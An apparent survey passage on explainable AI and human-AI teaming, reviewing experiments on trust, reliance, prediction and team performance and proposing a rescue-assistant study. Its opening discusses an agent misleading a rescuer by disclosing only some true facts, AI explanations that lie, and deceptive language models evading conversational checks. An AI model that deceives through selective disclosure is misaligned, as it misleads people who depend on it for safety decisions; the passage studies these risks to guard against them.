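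In model reconciliation, every correction the robot gives has to agree with its own model. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that without this rule, a robot could lie in its explanations. But true statements can also mislead, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing which facts to disclose, even if they are all true.

This can happen with a minimally complete explanation. Suppose both rubble and a gas leak block the 10-step route. Either fact alone makes the 16-step route look best, so the method treats them as equally good explanations. If the robot mentions only the rubble, the rescuer may send someone to clear it. A minimally monotonic explanation could also leave out the gas leak, because learning about it later wouldn't make the longer route look wrong. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020)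 reports that people value such formally equivalent explanations differently. The 2017 search method lets developers weight each fact separately, so it could favour the gas leak over the rubble. It would be safer to require the robot to report hazards whether or not they are needed to explain its plan.

With language models, there may be no explicit model to check an explanation against. The agentic interpretability proposal accepts that conversation may be the wrong tool if a model is deceptive, and recommends inspecting its internals in high-stakes cases. It also suggests combining the two, by having researchers alter a model's internals while the model explains what has changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its account consistent with evidence the researchers could see for themselves. The idea is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it.

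If developers reward explanations that people approve of, they will favour acceptable explanations over accurate ones whenever the two differ. Mirsky and colleagues recommend judging an agent by whether people delegate to it, check it and intervene appropriately, rather than by whether they approve of it. A prediction test can reveal omissions that approval would miss. After the robot has explained its route, someone could ask the rescuer what the robot would do if the rubble were gone. If she has heard only about the rubble, she will say that it would take the short corridor, and comparing her answer with the robot's plan will show that she is wrong.

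## Testing whether transparency improves trust and teamwork

An assistant might explain its advice accurately and show a rescuer exactly what it believes about her without helping her team save more people. She might still like the assistant more, follow it more often or understand it better. Researchers have to choose which of these effects to measure, because a display can improve one and worsen another. They also have to specify whether the display shows the agent's policy, which is how it chooses its own actions, or its model of the person.

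### What to measure

Experiments on human-AI teams can measure several things, and each can mislead on its own:

- Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), for example, used data from 409 people to develop scales for how cooperative an AI partner seems. A fall in stated trust can be a good result, as when TalkTuner's users discovered stereotyped answers.
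- Reliance is how often people follow the system's advice. It means little unless the experimenter counts right and wrong advice separately.
- Prediction is whether people can foresee what the system will do, or when it will fail.
- Workload is how demanding people find the task. A low workload may mean that the system helps, or that people have stopped trying to work with it.
- The team result is a score, a completion time or a number of victims rescued. It matters most, but many things besides the display affect it.

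Calibrated trust depends on reliance. Suppose a system's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people who reject its advice are right half the time. People using display A accept all the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice, while people using display B accept 90% of the right advice and only 20% of the wrong advice.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
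| Wrong advice accepted | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Advice accepted overall | 98% | 76% |
| Correct after rejecting advice | 1 of 2 | 12 of 24 |
| Correct decisions | 81% | 84% |

A developer who measured only how often people accept advice would choose display A, although people make better decisions with display B. Rejecting more advice does not in itself improve decisions. Someone who rejected 24% of the advice at random would accept as much as people do with display B but would decide correctly only 73% of the time, because most of the rejected advice would be correct.

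The example also shows why the team result alone is an insensitive measure. An experimenter would need about 2,500 decisions with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 81% and 84%. With only 50 decisions per display, about ten would involve wrong advice. People would accept nine of those ten with display A and two with display B, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

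The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues that measured reliance in this way. When a display added the agent's reasoning to basic information about its plan, people's correct use of its advice rose by 11% and their correct rejection of it by 12%. Adding the agent's uncertainty raised correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. This transparency about the agent's policy moved people towards display B.

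### Learning to predict a model

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, tested whether people could learn to predict the behaviour of a network that answers questions about pictures. The network behaved in ways a newcomer wouldn't expect. For example, it might answer a question about the colour of the grass by naming a dominant colour in the picture, even if there was no grass. Some participants predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others guessed its exact answer from 1,000 possibilities. Each person saw one question paired with 100 pictures, 50 for training and 50 for the test.

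Telling people after each training picture what the network had done raised their accuracy at predicting its success or failure from 63% to 76%, and at guessing its exact answer from 21% to 51%. Other participants received the same feedback along with one of three displays of the network's internal state. One showed the network's confidence in its top five answers, without naming them. The other two highlighted the parts of the picture that mattered to the answer, and one of these was GradCAM, which later passed the 2018 sanity checks. None of the displays produced a statistically significant improvement, and in some cases people did slightly worse.

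All three displays concerned the network's policy. With only 14 people for each combination of task and display, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But it shows that a display can depend on what a network has learned without helping people predict it. While trying out the tasks, the researchers found it easy to see patterns in the displays that weren't there.

The network's outputs did contain useful information. A program trained on the probabilities of all 1,000 answers predicted success or failure with 81% accuracy, compared with 60% for a simple cut-off on the network's confidence in its top answer. Comparing the program with people isn't fair, because it had about 81,000 training examples and they had 50. Still, the result suggests that a developer could show people a trained estimate of whether the system is about to fail, instead of its raw confidence.

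Another of their tests suggests that accuracy during training can be a misleading measure of learning. Some participants trained on groups of pictures for which the network gave the same answer. They guessed that answer 69% of the time during training, compared with 49% for people who trained on single pictures. When both groups were tested on single pictures, the first scored 42% and the second 51%. A display that makes a system easier to predict may teach people less about how the system behaves without the display.

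### Liking a partner and scoring well with it

In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate to build piles of cards in order. Each player sees her partner's cards but not her own, and can give only a limited number of simple hints. She therefore has to work out why her partner chose each hint, which makes the game a good test of whether partners understand each other.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners. SmartBot followed rules written by a person, while Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, using a method designed for working with unfamiliar partners. Players didn't know which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, but players preferred SmartBot in all seven direct comparisons of the partners' qualities, including trust, reliability and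 how well they understood it. Players disagreed only on which partner demanded more mental effort.

Three players who each scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Workload is harder to interpret. Some players commented that they found Other-Play undemanding because they had become frustrated and given up on coordinating with it.

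The experiment compared partners whose behaviour people found more or less understandable. It did not test the effect of displaying an agent's policy or its model of the player, because neither partner showed these to anyone. The partners also differed in many other ways, so understandability may not be the only reason for the preference. A follow-up with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), found that the team's final score predicted preferences less well than features of the agent's play, such as how varied its actions were and how well it worked with other AI agents. Preference is therefore a poor measure of performance, but it still matters because a rescue team may switch off an assistant it dislikes, however good the assistant is.

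### Explanations while the work is going on

Displays might help more when people have to coordinate with an agent from moment to moment. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested this in Minecraft, where a person and a software helper had to build a house from 89 objects. The helper could gather materials and make parts, but only the person could build. The helper used two small decision trees written by the researchers. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the helper's next action.

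The researchers compared three displays. One gave no explanation, one showed the trees' current outputs as short status phrases, and one drew the trees with the active branches highlighted. The helper acted on these same trees, so the explanations necessarily reflected how it chose its actions.

In the first study, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. They were equally aware of what was happening whichever of the three displays they saw. Both explanations improved their understanding of the helper's decisions, but only the full trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

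In the second study, 30 people who already knew Minecraft built the house themselves. The researchers classed 13 as novices and 17 as experts, based on how fast each had built a house alone. Novices finished sooner with the status phrases than with no explanation or with the full trees. Experts took longer when they had an explanation. The display that best helped spectators predict the helper was therefore not the best one for people building the house.

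A developer who relied only on questionnaires would have chosen the full trees. Participants rated the helper with these trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the helper with no explanation, although the trees did not clearly make either group faster.

### A partner that people can edit

Reading a policy might be more useful if people could also change it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested this in Overcooked with 50 people, ten in each of five groups. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. The groups differed in their partner and in what happened between rounds:

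- One group could edit the partner's decision tree.
- For another, the partner retrained for five minutes using a model of the person's recent play, then displayed its new tree.
- A third group saw the partner's tree, which never changed.
- A fourth played with that same unchanging partner but never saw the tree.
- The last group played with a neural network that had trained with many different partners.

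The third and fourth groups had an identical partner, so comparing them isolates the effect of seeing the policy. Seeing it gave no measurable benefit. Editing the policy did help in the kitchen where players could choose whether to cooperate, and the group that could edit did significantly better there than the other two. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced players to pass items to each other, editing gave no significant advantage.

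The neural network scored best overall, but it was a stronger player from the start. With simulated partners, it had averaged 403 points in one kitchen and 295 in the other, compared with 315 and 171 for the tree. The result shows that good readable partners are hard to train, but it doesn't show that reading a policy makes a team worse. After the researchers removed redundant branches, one tree had only two possible outcomes and the other had three, so people could see everything the partner might do but had few options.

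Editing also suited some people better than others. In the kitchen with optional cooperation, people who already knew about decision trees improved more, and opinions of the editing tool varied widely. A rescuer could press "I know" in response to a message but would be unlikely to rewrite her assistant's decision tree between missions.

All of these displays showed the partner's policy. The partner that retrained itself used a model of the person but never showed it to her, so she could see how the partner's behaviour had changed but not the model of her behind the change.

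### Telling people what the agent thinks of them

The house-building experiment did include such a display. Half the participants saw only how the helper chose its actions, and the other half also saw how it inferred what they were doing. Experts who saw both took significantly longer than experts who saw only how the helper chose its actions. Novices' times did not differ significantly.

This is a direct but narrow test of showing people an agent's model of them. It compares two small groups of experts, and the group that saw the model also had more to read. The model was of little use to its readers because it described what they were currently doing, which they already knew. A message such as "You may not have been told what two beeps mean" could instead tell a rescuer about something she had missed.

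DARPA's ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) ran larger rescue experiments. In its third study, teams of three searched a collapsed building in Minecraft. A medic diagnosed victims, an engineer cleared rubble, and a transporter moved victims quickly and carried a device that signalled whether a room contained victims. According to *TRIBE* (2026), each team completed two 17-minute missions, each starting with two minutes of planning. Each team had one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or no adviser.

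The AI advisers watched what the players did and sent them short text messages. In *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages by content. About 14% mainly stated what the adviser thought a player intended, believed or needed, such as "it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim". In the second mission, teams that received more of these messages tended to score lower (correlation −0.286) and rescue fewer critical victims (−0.242).

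These messages revealed the adviser's model of a person, but the result is only weak evidence against revealing it, because the advisers did not send the messages at random. An adviser that offers help when a player is struggling will send more of them to weak teams, even if the messages do no harm. The correlation with score is also modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation, and the researchers found no clear relation between score and the share of a team's messages that were of this kind. The analysis covered only teams with AI advisers, so it can't show whether those teams would have done better without one.

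A second analysis, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023), gives a better idea of what to put in a message. Teams scored higher when a larger proportion of the messages they received shared information (a correlation of 0.322) or reported the state of the mission (0.252). They scored lower when a larger proportion offered encouragement (−0.241). Encouragement made up 30% of all messages, and one team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. These results are also correlations, and teams that received the most encouragement tended to receive the most messages overall.

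Williams and colleagues suggest that players may have found remarks about themselves redundant. They expect players to benefit more from messages about a teammate that include advice, such as to coordinate with a medic who seemed to be ignoring how badly victims were hurt. Likewise, the rescue assistant should state the missing fact ("Two beeps mean a critical victim") rather than only its diagnosis ("You seem not to understand the signal"), so that the player gets the information she needs even if the diagnosis is wrong.

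*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, an account by ASIST researchers, suggests that advisers may be most valuable to less experienced or weaker teams. Teams with more aptitude for the task and for teamwork viewed their advisers more positively. If both are true, the teams that advisers help most may view them less favourably.

### What hundreds of experiments add

Individual experiments on teams are small, but researchers have combined hundreds of results on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Most involved decisions in which the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

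The table gives the average effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. Positive values mean people and AI did better together.

| Compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

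One experiment in that analysis used the same interface for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, so they reject more of its wrong advice and less of its right advice.

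The two analyses seem to disagree about explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and the researchers suggested that the field should put less emphasis on them. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. But display A would also produce such a gain. If people working alone were right half the time, it would raise their accuracy by 31 points, even though they would accept almost all of the AI's mistakes. The 2026 result could therefore reflect either better judgement or a greater tendency to accept whatever the AI proposes.

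The comparison is also exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so errors in reading the studies could have affected the result.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suggest why explanations often fail. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after making a decision. Without that feedback, people can't find out which explanations accompany good advice. In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although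 the 95% interval was −0.18 to 0.48.

The positive estimate rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and no experiment had varied the feedback itself. The picture-question experiment offers partial support, since feedback greatly improved people's predictions, but explanations added no further improvement. However, that experiment measured whether people could predict the network, not whether they made better decisions with its help.

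### Why results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Seeing the house-building helper's full decision tree helped people predict its actions and improved their opinion of it, but didn't make them build faster. If three experiments had each measured only one of these effects, their results would have seemed to conflict.

Time pressure explains more of it. A rescuer who spent five seconds reading an explanation at each of 20 doors would lose 100 seconds. That is a third of the five minutes she has to save critical victims, and enough time to treat six. The National Academies committee expects explanations under such conditions to help mainly by improving people's understanding for later occasions. For immediate decisions, it expects people to depend on a display they can take in at a glance. Others doubt that people in demanding military settings can spare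 attention even for such a display, and would teach them about the system before the mission or review it with them afterwards. This fits the results for the novice builders, who benefited from a short phrase but not from a tree.

Expertise can help or hinder people working with an AI agent. The expert builders probably expected the helper to do roughly what it did, so they learned little from the explanation, which took their attention. Experienced Hanabi players judged Other-Play more harshly than novices did, perhaps because its moves broke conventions they relied on. An expert may therefore need no explanation until the agent does something unexpected. Experts can also often tell when an agent's advice is wrong.

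Explanations can also make people accept wrong advice. The committee cites research in which explanations increased reliance even when they added no meaningful information. But in Bogani and colleagues' study of fraudulent emails, seeing a model's concepts helped people resist its mistakes, probably because they could check the concepts. People can't check a confidence score or a highlighted patch of a picture in the same way.

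### A test for the rescue assistant

Mutual theory of mind means that two partners each form a model of the other. The house-building game had a simple form of it, because the helper inferred what the player was doing and the player could see how the helper decided. A language model could go further by revising its model of the rescuer when she replies. Mirsky and colleagues propose judging such explicit partner models by whether they improve anticipation, clarification and recovery from misunderstandings, over time and with different partners.

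For the rescue assistant, the main difficulty is to separate the benefit of showing the rescuer its model of her from the benefit of telling her what the beeps mean. An experimenter could randomly assign players to one of four versions, each of which acts when a player walks past a door after a double beep:

- The assistant sends nothing.
- It advises her to go back.
- It adds the reason for its advice: two beeps mean that there is a critical victim inside.
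- It gives the same advice and reason, then adds that she may not have been told this, because she has passed two doors after hearing the signal. She can answer "I know" or "Tell me more".

Comparing the second and third versions tests the effect of transparency about the assistant's policy. Comparing the third and fourth tests whether it helps to show the rescuer the assistant's model of her and let her correct it. The fourth message is longer, so the experimenter should add a harmless sentence to the third to make their lengths similar. Otherwise a difference between them might only reflect reading time, as it may have for the expert builders.

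Some players should already know the signal and have an urgent reason to walk past. The assistant will then sometimes be wrong about them, and the experimenter can see whether they correct it or obey it and turn back. The assistant should also sometimes send players to an empty room, because the experimenter can't tell whether people trust a system too much if it is always right. Players should find out after each mission which advice was right, and play enough missions to use what they learn.

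The main result would be the number of critical victims rescued. The experimenter would also record how much time each message took and how often players accepted right and wrong advice. The experimenter could pause the game before some doors and ask players what the assistant will do next. In the last mission, the assistant should stay silent. If players from the fourth group then turn back at a double beep but can't say what it means, they have learned the behaviour the assistant encouraged without learning the reason for it.
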